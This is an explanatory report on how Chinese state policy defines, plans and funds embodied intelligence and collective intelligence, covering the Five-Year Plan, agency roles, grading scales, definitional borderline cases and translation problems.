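# Embodied and collective intelligence in Chinese state policy: meanings, programmes and oversight

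## How Chinese AI and robotics policy is made

Embodied intelligence (具身智能) is artificial intelligence that perceives, decides and acts through a body, as a warehouse robot does. Collective intelligence (群体智能) is problem-solving that arises from many interacting members, such as software programs that divide a task among themselves. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the highest-level plan in China's planning system for 2026 to 2030, the government commits to encouraging work on both technologies while it explores paths to general AI, meaning AI that can perform most intellectual tasks humans can.

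What such a phrase requires depends mostly on the type of document it appears in and the verb before it. Chinese policy documents form a rough hierarchy. Those at the top carry the most political weight, but companies' legal duties usually come from documents lower down.

### The Five-Year Plan and the yearly reports

China has made five-year plans since 1953. Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, described the customary process in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明* (2026), the speech that introduced a planning bill. The Central Committee of the Communist Party first issues recommendations (建议). The State Council, China's cabinet, then drafts the plan, formally titled an "outline" (纲要), and the National People's Congress, the legislature, votes on it. On 12 March 2026 the legislature wrote this process into the National Development Planning Law and approved the 15th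 plan, as Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported.

The State Council, China's cabinet, has little room to depart from the Party's recommendations, although they are not law. Article 7 of the new law, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, requires the State Council to base the plan on them, and Article 15 requires the draft to go back to the Party leadership before it goes to the legislature.

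The plan mainly binds officials. Ministries and local governments must make policies that fit its industrial direction (Article 26), and their superiors use progress on the plan as an "important reference" in judging their work (Article 34). Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks and projects, within the ordinary budget rules (Article 27). One stated function of the plan is to guide and regulate the conduct of "social actors", but the law contains no penalty for firms that do not follow the plan.

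The 15th plan has eighteen parts and 62 chapters, on subjects including steel, childcare and Taiwan. Part Two covers industry, Part Three science and Part Four digital technology, so robots and AI appear in several places. Numbered boxes between the chapters list projects, except the first, which lists twenty national indicators, each labelled "binding" (约束性) or "anticipatory" (预期性). In the English text, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, eight of the twenty are binding. They cover years of schooling, carbon and other environmental measures, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. None of the twenty is about robots or AI models. The closest are two anticipatory targets, for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year and for core digital industries to reach 12.5% of GDP by 2030.

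Under Chapter 62, the government will divide and assign responsibility for binding indicators and for tasks in public services, the environment and security. For anticipatory indicators and industrial development tasks, it will create "a favorable policy, institutional, and legal environment". Growing a robot industry is clearly an industrial development task. The plan's tasks on AI regulation, such as better algorithm registration and security assessment, are harder to place because they could count as either security work or industrial policy.

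Each March the premier also delivers a Government Work Report with priorities for the year ahead, and the legislature votes on that too. China Daily (2026) reported the approval of the 2026 report alongside the plan. A more detailed annual plan accompanies the work report. In 2026 the planning commission presented the annual plan on the cabinet's behalf in *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), which opens with a review of the previous year's plan. These yearly texts can set deadlines for five-year goals. Under Article 23 of the planning law, the annual plan must break the five-year indicators down into yearly ones.

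### Who does what

Seven bodies recur in AI and robotics policy.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning commission. It drafts the five-year and annual plans and checks provincial plans against them.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes policy for manufacturing, robots included, and organises much of the standard-writing.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and AI services. It is a Party office as well as a state one.
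- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) organises national research programmes.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as owner of the big central state firms.
- The National Data Administration, which sits under the NDRC, handles policy on data as an economic resource.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles foreign trade, including export controls.

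Government agencies often act in pairs or threes, and the choice of agencies suggests the purpose. MIIT and SASAC, for instance, jointly launched a 2026 campaign to train humanoid robots in real workplaces, according to *补上具身智能发展短板* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. MIIT knows the robot makers, and SASAC can press state firms to open their factories.

### Opinions, action plans and standards

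Most AI and robotics policy is issued below the level of the plan, under titles such as "opinions" (意见) or "notice" (通知). Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg class these texts as "regulatory documents", which are not formally law but are treated as law in practice. Brookings' *China’s central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* says they have general binding force for a certain period, and notes that agencies have used them to impose fees and certification requirements on the public. The State Council has long tried to reduce their number.

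Formal "departmental rules" (部门规章) have a firmer legal basis than opinions. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a guide to that year's amendments to the law on lawmaking, explains that ministries, commissions and certain other agencies with regulatory powers may issue them. MIIT can therefore publish either a rule or an opinion on the same subject, and its choice is a good indication of how settled the policy is.

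Opinions of the State Council rank highest among the informal texts. The State Council (2025) addressed its opinions on "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, to provincial governments and to its own ministries. Companies are not among the addressees, although the goals depend on them: adoption of new smart devices and agents should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. (An agent, in current Chinese policy, is a system able to perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously.)

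A ministry's "guiding opinions" set a direction for one industry. In 2023 MIIT did this for humanoid robots in *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, with goals for 2025 and 2027. "Implementation opinions" put a higher-level document into effect. The CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued a set on AI agents in May 2026. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) cites the magazine Caixin's view that they support AI Plus and its 70% goal. It also cites the lawyer Wang Xinrui, who thinks their real audience is governments, public institutions, state firms and the largest platform companies, which now have rules for running pilots. Provinces and cities then write their own action plans (行动计划), usually with more numbers.

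A directive's wording matters as much as its rank. The Würzburg slides sort central directives by colour. Grey ones use ambiguous language about what people may do and leave room for experiment, black ones state clearly what people may do, and red ones state clearly what they may not do. One document can mix all three. The agent opinions list many uses to promote, but also forbid agents to go beyond what their users have authorised. "Explore" (探索), which appears often in the Five-Year Plan, is among the greyest terms in Chinese policy.

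Technical standards can make policy a condition of sale. Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails a mandatory national standard (code GB) covering it. Recommended national standards (code GB/T) are voluntary, but many firms have to follow them in practice because buyers or government tenders require it. A recommended standard also becomes compulsory if a regulation incorporates it. Industry standards, which ministries issue for their own sectors, are recommended too.

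In its 2025 standards work plan, *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点*, MIIT aimed to produce more than 1,800 industry standards and to organise work on more than 100 mandatory national ones, which it tied to the "safety floor" of industrial development. A newly announced Chinese robot standard is therefore more likely than not to be voluntary, and the exceptions tend to concern safety.

### Following "embodied intelligence" through the documents

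Embodied AI first appeared in the Government Work Report on 5 March 2025, as *China's Gov't Work Report Mentions 'Embodied AI', '6G' for First Time* noted that day (Chen and Zhang, 2025). Premier Li Qiang listed it with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G among the "industries of the future" (未来产业), an official category for sectors that are not yet mature and that the state chooses to cultivate early. The official English summary on gov.cn adds that China will "establish a mechanism to increase funding" for such industries. The report did not specify a sum, a target for robots or a ministry in charge.

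The Party's recommendations for the new plan followed in October 2025. *具身智能十大观察* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, quotes the relevant sentence. The Party's list of industries now also included hydrogen and fusion energy and brain-computer interfaces, and the Party wanted all the listed industries to become new sources of economic growth. The state was to explore various technical routes, typical uses, viable business models and rules for market regulation, which means that the Party regarded all of these as open questions. Embodied intelligence had gained political status but still had no numerical target or budget.

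The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 repeats the sentence almost word for word, and the State Council added plans for demonstration projects, national research institutes for future industries, and pioneer zones in regions with strong universities and factories. The official Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), also gives embodied intelligence its own entry in a box of ten technologies. The entry provides for coordinated training grounds (实训场), where robots practise tasks and generate data, and for work on models, components and humanoid products. It specifies no date, quantity, funding amount or responsible ministry. Because it is an industrial development task, it is to be carried out through the "favorable environment" described in Chapter 62.

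The premier's 2026 report, from the same session, repeats the term. *Nurturing new growth drivers seen as major economic development priority* (Li Jiaying, 2026) quotes Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy, who takes the report's five named directions as a sign that the state has finished choosing its future industries. This seems too strong. The government promises "dynamic adjustment" of the category in the plan, and the premier's 2026 list already omits biomanufacturing, which was on the 2025 list, and adds green energy and brain-computer interfaces. Embodied intelligence is on both lists, which is better evidence of priority than either mention alone.

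Numerical targets for robots appear at city level. Beijing's action plan for 2025 to 2027, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, comes from the municipal science and technology commission. By 2027 the city wants at least 50 core firms, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale uses, and total output above 10,000 units. None of these headline targets is an amount of money. The commission's drafting note, *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*, groups the work into 17 tasks and lists the obstacles as algorithms that have not yet converged on one approach, expensive hardware, and difficulty in finding commercial uses.

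The Beijing plan is older than the national plan it seems to carry out. Its consultation draft appears to date from January 2025, before the premier had used the term "embodied intelligence" in a work report, and MIIT's humanoid robot opinions are older still. A ministry and at least one city were therefore already working on the field before the central texts made it a higher priority.

For a long time, localities normally tried policies first and the centre approved the results afterwards, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026). China Policy argues that the new planning law reverses this order, with the centre setting the scope and limits of local pilots in advance. The law supports this reading fairly well. Provinces must now send their draft five-year plans to the NDRC for alignment before their own legislatures vote, and lesser local policies must fit the national plan's direction.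 Later city plans for robots may therefore resemble the national text more closely than Beijing city's plan does.

### What a mention is worth

When these documents name a technology, that is good evidence that the leadership considers it a priority, and officials act on it. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati treats the AI Plus percentages as aspirations and reports the view that they signal to Party cadres and firms where to direct their efforts. Officials respond partly because of their careers. China Policy summarises the economist Zhou Li'an's work on "political tournaments", in which officials compete for promotion on simple numerical criteria, work hard on whatever is visible and neglect the rest. On this account, one would expect many cities to publish robot plans, including some with no particular advantage in robots.

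Article 27 gives the plan's priority tasks first claim on central funds, but China Policy judges the mechanisms that link planning to budgeting "underdeveloped". Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, conceded something similar when he explained the planning bill to legislators in April 2025, saying that the goals of past plans had not always matched the policy tools for reaching them. The phrase "establish a mechanism" is not evidence that money has moved, unlike a budget line, a fund's accounts or a published tender.

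Evidence that AI rules are enforced requires a departmental rule or a mandatory standard, and preferably a case in which a regulator used it, rather than just a promise to improve the rules.

Success is the hardest thing to judge from a policy text, partly because the targets often count the wrong thing. Beijing could pass its target of 10,000 units on schedule without knowing whether the factories that bought them produce any more than before. Arcesati suggests that productivity per worker in each industry would be a better measure than the number of robots in use, and points out that many of the local governments now joining the AI campaign are short of cash.

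## What "embodied intelligence" means in Chinese policy

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives "embodied intelligence" (具身智能) its own entry but no definition. The working definitions come from researchers, standards bodies and a Beijing district, and they differ on what the term covers. Beijing's target of 10,000 units by 2027 is therefore easier or harder to meet depending on which machines count. If driverless delivery vans count, one company could nearly reach it. Neolix had deployed more than 7,500 of them worldwide by July 2025, according to *具身智能发展报告* (2026), a survey of the field by Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. If only humanoid robots count, the target is much harder to meet.

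### The definitions

具身 means roughly "having a body". *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review from Xi'an Jiaotong University, traces the idea to embodied cognition, a theory in philosophy and psychology that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings as well as on the brain. Robotics had its own version of the idea. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks argued that a robot needs only a direct loop between sensing and acting, without an elaborate internal picture of the world.

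Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University wrote a definition of embodied intelligence for the China Computer Federation in 2023. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adopts it. Lu and Wang define embodied intelligence as an intelligent system that perceives and acts through a physical body, and that gathers information, understands problems, decides and acts by interacting with its environment. Having a body, as a crane does, is not enough, because the system's behaviour must also come out of that interaction. They contrast this with "Internet AI", which learns from large, fixed collections of data.

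Haidian, a district of Beijing, published a three-year plan for embodied intelligence in April 2024. District officials defined embodiment as the ability of a system or machine to interact with environments in real time through perception and interaction. The English version by Hannas and colleagues has "[physical and virtual]" environments, so a character in a computer simulation could count as embodied. The square brackets are theirs, and brackets normally mark words that a translator has supplied, so the Haidian plan is slightly weaker evidence for virtual bodies than it first appears.

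The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms standards, has a narrower definition in its 2025 standard F.748.66. ITU's *Embodied AI*, a guide to its work in this area, describes embodied AI as connecting large AI models to physical devices such as robots. CAICT renders the standard's definition as AI integrated with a physical entity that can interact autonomously with the physical world and adapt to its environment. This definition excludes virtual bodies and, unlike Lu and Wang's, explicitly requires autonomy. CAICT's own account has three elements (a body, an intelligent core, and interaction with the environment) and insists that the result is more than "AI plus robots".

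The boxed entry in the Five-Year Plan is closer to a work order than a definition. Besides the training grounds, the government commits itself to:

- joint training that combines virtual and real settings
- research on "physical AI" (物理人工智能)
- models and algorithms that integrate a robot's "brain" and "cerebellum"
- work on the robot body and its core parts
- faster upgrading and use of "humanoid robots and other forms" of product

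Humanoids are the only form the planners name, but their wording explicitly allows for others. The entry mentions simulation as a way to train machines that will later work in the real world. Nothing in it suggests that the planners regard a simulated robot as a product in its own right.

MIIT has since proposed a definition of humanoid robots, the part of the field that gets the most public attention. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports the definition from a draft guideline that was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The draft defines humanoid robots as "intelligent terminals" that run on AI, resemble people in form and ability, and can carry out complex tasks on their own. Chinese policy ordinarily uses "terminal" for devices such as phones, so humanoids may count towards the AI Plus goal for adoption of new smart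 devices if the final guideline keeps this wording. There are currently too few of them to affect progress towards that goal much.

"Human-like form" is also a loose term. Many Chinese robots have a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, and CAICT counts these as humanoids along with two-legged robots. Over half of the embodied robots launched at the 2025 World Robot Conference had wheels and arms, so a rule that required legs would exclude much of what Chinese firms sell.

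### Brain, cerebellum and body

Chinese officials compare a robot's software to the human nervous system. In its 2023 opinions on humanoids, MIIT called for a "brain" based on large AI models, to improve perception, control of behaviour and interaction with people. The "cerebellum" (小脑, literally "small brain") coordinates movement. Beijing's action plan aims for major breakthroughs in both by 2027.

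Suppose a worker tells a warehouse robot to put a box on a trolley. The work divides roughly as follows.

1. Cameras and microphones supply a view of the room and the spoken order. Sensors in the joints and an inertial sensor, which registers tilt and acceleration, supply the robot's own posture.
2. The brain, often a large model trained on both language and images, works out which object is the box and which is the trolley. It splits the order into smaller jobs: walk to the box, crouch, grip it, stand up, carry it, put it down.
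3. For each job, planning software finds a path clear of obstacles and turns it into a trajectory, meaning the position of each joint at each moment. Xu and colleagues treat this as a separate module from the decisions in step 2.
4. The cerebellum converts the trajectory into motor commands and keeps the robot upright. Lifting the box moves the robot's centre of gravity forward, so the hips and ankles have to compensate while the arms rise.
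5. The body does the lifting. Motors supply the force, reducers (gearing that trades speed for torque) pass it to the joints, and a hand or gripper holds the box.
6. The sensors register the result and the loop starts again. If the box slips, the cerebellum can tighten the grip. If the box has gone, the brain needs a new plan.

The system has two levels because controlling the body requires much faster updates than planning does. CAICT cites Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the American firm Agility Robotics, for the usual rates of about 1 to 10 updates a second for planning and decisions, and at least 100 for control of the body. A large model that takes a fifth of a second to reassess the scene is too slow to correct a stumble. Helix, a system from the American company Figure AI, plans at 7 to 9 updates a second and controls the body at 200. According to Xu and colleagues, the later Helix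 02 adds a third layer for balance and contact that runs at 1,000 updates a second.

Engineers build embodied intelligence in several ways. In a layered design, they train the brain and cerebellum separately and connect them. The Chinese company Galbot, for example, uses a large model to call on ready-made skills such as navigating, grasping or opening a drawer. Such a robot needs less data and its makers can inspect the parts, but information may arrive late and errors add up from one module to the next. In an end-to-end design, one model goes from images and instructions straight to movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) did this by treating robot actions as another kind of text for a language model to produce. This design is simpler and may generalise better, but it needs far more data from real robots and its failures are hard to explain. Other groups are working on "world models",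 which predict the results of possible actions so that the robot can choose among them.

It would be a mistake to read the plan's phrase "integrated brain and cerebellum" (大小脑一体化) as a choice of architecture. The phrase suggests the end-to-end design, in which Xu and colleagues describe the two as deeply coupled, but it would fit equally well the models CAICT describes that keep a slow and a fast system inside one trained whole. The central planners also want various technical routes explored. Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025), the official English text of the city's industrial plan, lists both "dual-system" and "end-to-end" designs to explore.

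The choice affects how accidents can be investigated. If a robot with a layered design drops the box on someone's foot, an investigator can check whether the error came from the brain's assessment of the object or the cerebellum's control of balance. A single network may have no boundary between these functions to examine.

CAICT considers the "cerebellum", which handles motor skills, the more mature half of the system, and sees the "brain" and its coordination with the cerebellum as the bottleneck. The robots that danced and boxed at public events in 2025 had learned their movements in simulation, and people then programmed the sequence or steered them by remote control. The robots' motor skills were impressive, but people did much of the brain's job.

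### The G1–G5 grades

In October 2024 a grading guide for embodied intelligence appeared in Shanghai, with five stages from G1 to G5. It is a group standard, which an association issues for voluntary use, rather than national policy. Xu and colleagues give its number as T/SAIAS 016-2024 and its publisher as the Shanghai artificial intelligence industry association. Hannas and colleagues attribute it to China's National Library of Standards, but the library seems only to have catalogued it.

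Local publicity contributed to the confusion. Li Qian's *Shanghai takes national lead in humanoid robots* reported that a Shanghai humanoid robot innovation centre and leading firms had unveiled the guide and a classification guide for humanoids as the country's first standards for such robots. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality listed both as "industry standards" among the city's 2024 achievements, although ministries issue formal industry standards.

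The guide grades a system on perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy and generalisation (how well it handles unfamiliar situations). In Xu and colleagues' summary, a G1 system relies on preset rules or simple perception and can do basic operations in a limited setting. G2 and G3 systems combine several senses, adapt to changes and keep improving from data. G4 and G5 represent general intelligence, with systems that make their own decisions and carry out complex tasks. Hannas and colleagues identify G5 with general AI, so the guide is one of the clearer signs that some Chinese standard-writers see embodiment as a route to general AI.

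A robot that lifts identical boxes from a marked spot might be at G1, while one that copes when the box is askew or the lighting changes might be at G2 or G3. A robot at the top of the scale could tidy an unfamiliar warehouse on request. Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart. CAICT complains that most existing scales consist of conceptual descriptions, with few measurable indicators that a tester could use.

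There are also several competing scales. The Chinese Institute of Electronics issued one for humanoids in May 2025 (T/CIE 298-2025), which rates perception, learning, execution and cooperation separately, each from L1 to L5. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin have a scale for embodied general AI whose L1 is a robot that reliably completes a single task. Wang Feng and Mao Sitong adapted theirs from the levels used for self-driving cars, and their Level 1 is a machine with no perception, which repeats a fixed path or obeys a remote control. A robot that reliably sorts one kind of parcel by sight would therefore be L1 on Wang and Sun's scale and Level 2 on Wang and Mao's. A buyer who sees "L2" in a brochure learns little without knowing which scale it refers to.

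The China Electronics Standardization Institute is leading the drafting of a national standard for grading embodied intelligence. A working group under MIIT is also writing general rules for classification and grading, and MIIT's August 2026 draft calls for standard methods of grading humanoids. The closest thing to an official test so far is an industry standard for benchmark testing, which CAICT and more than 40 other organisations drafted. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) calls it the first industry standard for embodied AI and gives 1 June 2026 as its start date. The standard covers how to test a system, so it may eventually provide the measurements that the grading scales lack.

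### Neighbouring terms

An **industrial robot** is named for where it works. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市促进智能机器人产业高质量创新发展行动方案（2023-2025 年）* (2023) classifies industrial robots as one kind of "intelligent robot", alongside service and general-purpose robots. It defines an intelligent robot as one that can perceive, understand and decide, with some ability to work by itself in unstructured or changing environments. This is very close to Lu and Wang's definition of embodied intelligence, and an industrial robot can meet it. Many people still associate the term "industrial robot" with early machines such as the Unimate of 1959, which repeated movements that a person had programmed or demonstrated and could not sense their surroundings.

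"Humanoid", by contrast, mainly describes a robot's shape. A robot dog can have embodied intelligence without being humanoid, and a human-shaped machine that replays a recorded dance has little of that intelligence. MIIT's draft definition of a humanoid robot includes autonomy as well as form, so read strictly, it would exclude the dancing machine.

Hannas and colleagues use **physical AI** as another name for embodied AI. The Chinese planners seem to use the term more narrowly, since they list physical AI research as one task in the embodied intelligence entry, next to models and components. They do not explain the difference. They may mean that physical AI is the underlying science of how a model comes to understand weight, friction and contact, and that embodied intelligence is the wider field, including the machines.

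The line between embodied intelligence and a software **agent** is less clear. Hannas and colleagues note that people usually associate agents with action in virtual environments, and the plan lists agents, embodied intelligence and collective intelligence as separate technologies. But the 2026 policy's definition of an agent does not exclude physical machines, and Xu and colleagues define an embodied robot as an agent with a physical body. The warehouse robot could easily be both, in which case two sets of policies would apply to it.

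### Five borderline cases

The table applies each definition literally. The last column shows where such a machine belongs in the Five-Year Plan, which is often somewhere else.

| Machine | Lu and Wang | Haidian | ITU | CAICT's list of products | Heading in the Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm on a fixed programme | No | No | No | No | Robots |
| Welding arm that sees and adjusts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Robots, perhaps embodied intelligence |
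| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intelligent connected vehicles |
| Drone that navigates by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low-altitude equipment |
| Powered exoskeleton | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful | Yes | Not named |
| Character in a simulation | No | Yes, with the bracketed words | No | No | Only as a means of training |

Two welding arms with nearly the same hardware can differ in whether they count as embodied intelligence. An arm that repeats a fixed path does not qualify, because it has a body but does not respond to its surroundings. It qualifies if engineers add a camera and a model that finds the seam and corrects the torch, which CAICT expects factories to do with little or no change to the mechanical structure. The G1 grade makes the distinction less clear, because a machine that follows preset rules can reach it. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy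 and Informatization included welding robots in its 2024 call for model products (*关于征集《2024年度上海市智能机器人标杆企业与应用场景推荐目录》的通知*), but under "intelligent robots", the older and apparently safer label.

Self-driving cars fit every definition of embodied intelligence, and CAICT calls intelligent vehicles the fastest type to reach practical use. But the government's plan lists intelligent vehicles and robots among the "emerging industries", which it considers more mature, and embodied intelligence among the future industries. A robot's hardware therefore belongs to an emerging industry and its intelligence to a future one. The distinction makes sense for planners who want to fund what is not yet ready, but it does not tell them which category a machine belongs in.

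Whether **drones** count as embodied intelligence depends on who or what is flying them. A camera drone steered by a person doesn't count under the ITU's wording, because the person makes all the decisions. CAICT has in mind machines like SUPER, a drone from the University of Hong Kong that finds its way through dense woodland without satellite positioning or a prepared map.

The exoskeleton is the hardest case to classify because its autonomy is limited. It has sensors, motors and software that detects the wearer's intended movement and adds force, but the wearer decides where to go and the machine controls only how hard to push. CAICT includes it under new intelligent products, but it fits none of Xu and colleagues' types of body, which range from fixed arms to underwater robots. Lu and Wang's definition could stretch to cover it, while the ITU's fits it badly.

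On balance, "embodied intelligence" in current Chinese usage usually refers to systems with a physical body, and simulation is where those systems train. The ITU standard, CAICT's report, and Xu and colleagues all require a physical entity. Zheng, Yang and colleagues, in *具身智能发展趋势与展望*, describe an agent that interacts with its environment through a physical carrier. Hannas and colleagues conclude that Chinese usage covers physical and virtual embodiment alike, which would include a simulated character that has limbs and learns by trial and error. Some texts do use the term this way, and panels on "real and virtual open worlds" at Chinese conferences support their reading.

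The answers are worth money. Shanghai's plan, in force until July 2028, contains no definition of embodied intelligence, yet the city offers:

- up to 30% of the investment in a research project, to a limit of 50 million yuan
- computing vouchers of up to 40 million yuan a year for firms "engaging in embodied intelligence"
- a reward of up to 5% of the contract value, to a limit of 5 million yuan, for selling or leasing embodied intelligent robots

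A firm with a 20 million yuan contract for welding arms could receive up to 1 million yuan if officials accept the arms as embodied intelligence. Officials may well narrow the term in the application rules for each scheme, but until they do, firms have an incentive to relabel their products. The city also supports "digital twin" training platforms, so a simulation company can get a subsidy for its software even if the software isn't embodied intelligence.

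Forecasts are just as sensitive to what is counted. CAICT adds up 2030 figures from the market research firm Grand View Research to get about $340 billion for humanoids, self-driving cars and drones. Humanoids account for only $4 billion of that, or just over 1%. The car figure is for automation levels 1 to 3, at which a human driver still has a role, so many of those cars would fail the ITU's autonomy condition. A very large figure for the "embodied intelligence market" may therefore include cars.

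The label "embodied intelligence" matters less for regulation when a machine already has its own rules. The city of Beijing has had a regulation on autonomous vehicles since April 2025, and it applies whether or not a car is called embodied. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to advance legislation on intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy, which includes drones. The list is open-ended but does not name embodied intelligence. A general-purpose robot in a shop or a home has no such established rules, so the wording of a new definition could decide whether any specific rule applies to it.

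The autonomy condition in MIIT's draft could let a maker argue that a remotely controlled machine is not a "humanoid robot". Many humanoids now work under remote control, including those that people steer to collect training data. They weigh as much as autonomous ones, and CAICT lists malicious remote operation among the ways a humanoid might fall on or injure someone.

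## What "collective intelligence" means in Chinese policy

Chinese officials and researchers use "collective intelligence" (群体智能) for three different things: people who cooperate online, as the editors of Wikipedia do; machines that coordinate with one another, as a formation of drones may; and software agents that divide up a job, each running on a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text). These meanings have no common core, whereas most definitions of embodied intelligence start from a machine with a body. The industry and technology chapters of the 15th Five-Year Plan use "collective intelligence" twice without defining it, probably in two different senses.

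### Why there are so many translations

群体 means a group or population and 智能 means intelligence, so the literal translation is "group intelligence". That isn't the usual English name of any research field. Researchers use "swarm intelligence" for the coordinated behaviour of ants, bees and birds, and for robots that work on similar principles. "Crowd intelligence" recalls crowdsourcing, in which an organisation opens a task to anyone who wants to help. "Collective intelligence" is the broadest term and applies equally to people and machines. A translator has to guess which of these the Chinese writer meant.

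Chinese also has narrower words, and engineers often call a group of coordinating machines a 集群 (cluster) or, for drones, a 蜂群 (bee swarm). English translators tend to lose these distinctions. Hannas and colleagues, for example, translate both 群体 and 集群 as "swarm". They use "swarm embodied intelligence" for 群体具身智能, a research area in a 2025 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. They use "cloud-brain swarm intelligence" for 云脑集群智能, which a robot district in Shanghai wants to build.

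The most striking case is the State Council's *New Generation AI Development Plan* (2017), the document that made AI a national strategy. Four specialists produced the standard English version, Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*. They rendered 群体智能 and its short form 群智 in at least six ways:

| Chinese | English version | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 群智开放 | the opening of swarm intelligence | features of the new stage of AI |
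| 群体智能 | mass intelligence | list of basic theories |
| 群体智能理论 | collective intelligence theory | the same paragraph, further down |
| 群智空间 | crowd intelligence space | key technologies |
| 群体智能服务平台 | group intelligent service platforms | support platforms |
| 群智决策系统 | cluster decision-making systems | support platforms |

The translators may have divided the text among themselves, but the result can mislead. One English sentence contains a promise of support for "swarm perception, cooperation, and evolution" at a national scale of tens of millions, which a reader could easily take to mean tens of millions of drones. The Chinese sentence begins with mass cooperation over the internet, so the tens of millions are almost certainly people and their devices.

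Chinese researchers do not agree on an English name either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2017) use "crowd" in *Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era*. Two of them, Wu Wenjun of Beihang University and Wang Huaimin, later co-wrote a study for the Chinese Academy of Engineering whose English abstract uses "collective". Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also use "collective" in *Collective Intelligence*, and list "swarm intelligence" as a keyword. Jin Yaochu's group at Westlake University uses "swarm" throughout.

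### The 2017 plan: mostly people on the internet

In 2017, the State Council named collective intelligence as one of five fields in which China was to make important progress by 2020, along with big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous systems. Collective intelligence was also among the fields in which officials wanted major breakthroughs by 2030.

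In a box of basic theories, the drafters split the subject into four lines of research: how a group is structured and organised; what gives members an incentive and how group intelligence emerges; how a group learns; and general models for computing all of this. "Emergence" (涌现) means that a group shows an ability that no member has alone. A second box covers technologies, from finding and sharing knowledge to combining people with machines. A third lists what the state wanted to have built:

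- a computing platform for "crowd innovation" (群智众创)
- a service system for crowd innovation in science and technology
- an automated system for developing and checking software with a crowd
- a system for learning and innovation in crowd-built software
- a system for group decisions in open environments
- a service system for the sharing economy

Little of this requires robots. The drafters asked for a theory of collective intelligence "based on the internet" (基于互联网) and for incentive algorithms, which suit volunteers and customers because, unlike drones, they need a reason to take part. The paper by Li, Wu and colleagues, published about half a year earlier, also started from how the internet had changed the conditions for AI.

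Coordination between machines had a separate heading, "autonomous coordinated control and optimised decision-making" (自主协同控制与优化决策), which covered unmanned systems that sense and decide together. The division was unclear in one place, because the technology box for collective intelligence also listed cooperative decision and control in "mobile collective intelligence" (移动群体智能). That term could mean people with phones, vehicles, or both.

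A reader who searches the 2017 plan for 群体智能 to find drone swarms will mostly find passages about online collaboration, as on Wikipedia, and will miss the section on unmanned systems. The search can also return a false match. In a health care passage about wearable devices and health data, the drafters call for stronger 群体智能健康管理. This contains the same four characters, but it almost certainly divides into 群体 ("groups") and 智能健康管理 ("smart health management"), and means "smart health management for groups".

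### How researchers widened the term

By 2024 the Beihang researchers had extended their definition of collective intelligence to include machines. In *群体智能及产业集群发展战略研究*, the study for the Academy of Engineering, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define it as a form of intelligence beyond that of any individual. It emerges when an organisation and its incentives attract, gather and manage large numbers of agents, who tackle a hard task together by cooperating or competing of their own accord. They add in brackets that agents include both people and intelligent robots.

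They divide the field into four branches. The first, the theory of multi-agent systems, is the foundation. It deals with how several decision-makers can reach a good joint result through central planning, rules copied from animals, or learning by trial and error. Unmanned swarms apply this theory to vehicles, drones, boats and small satellites. Open-source software is the human branch, in which people write code together in public. In the last branch, federated learning, several parties train a model together without handing over their data. Each trains on its own records and shares only the resulting model settings. A hospital, for instance, could help improve a diagnostic model while keeping its patients' files in the building.

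These four share a problem more than a technology. Each has to get many parties with their own information, and sometimes their own interests, to produce something useful. Wu, Zheng and colleagues find incentives in both the open-source and the federated branches, since a firm that shares model settings also weighs its costs and risks against its gains. They treat the platform economy as the fullest expression of collective intelligence in economic life, and they include ride-hailing, traffic lights and container ports as applications. The weakness of this definition is its breadth, since it is hard to think of a large online business that it would exclude.

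The third meaning arrived with language models. Wu, Zheng and colleagues write that older systems, whose members followed rules copied from birds or ants, were often "groups without intelligence" (群而不智). Such systems are simple and reliable when the setting and task stay the same, but they cope badly when either changes. The 2024 study predicts that groups of agents with general abilities will replace specialised ones as language models supply understanding and planning. It also predicts that these models will help machine swarms by dividing up tasks and doing high-level planning.

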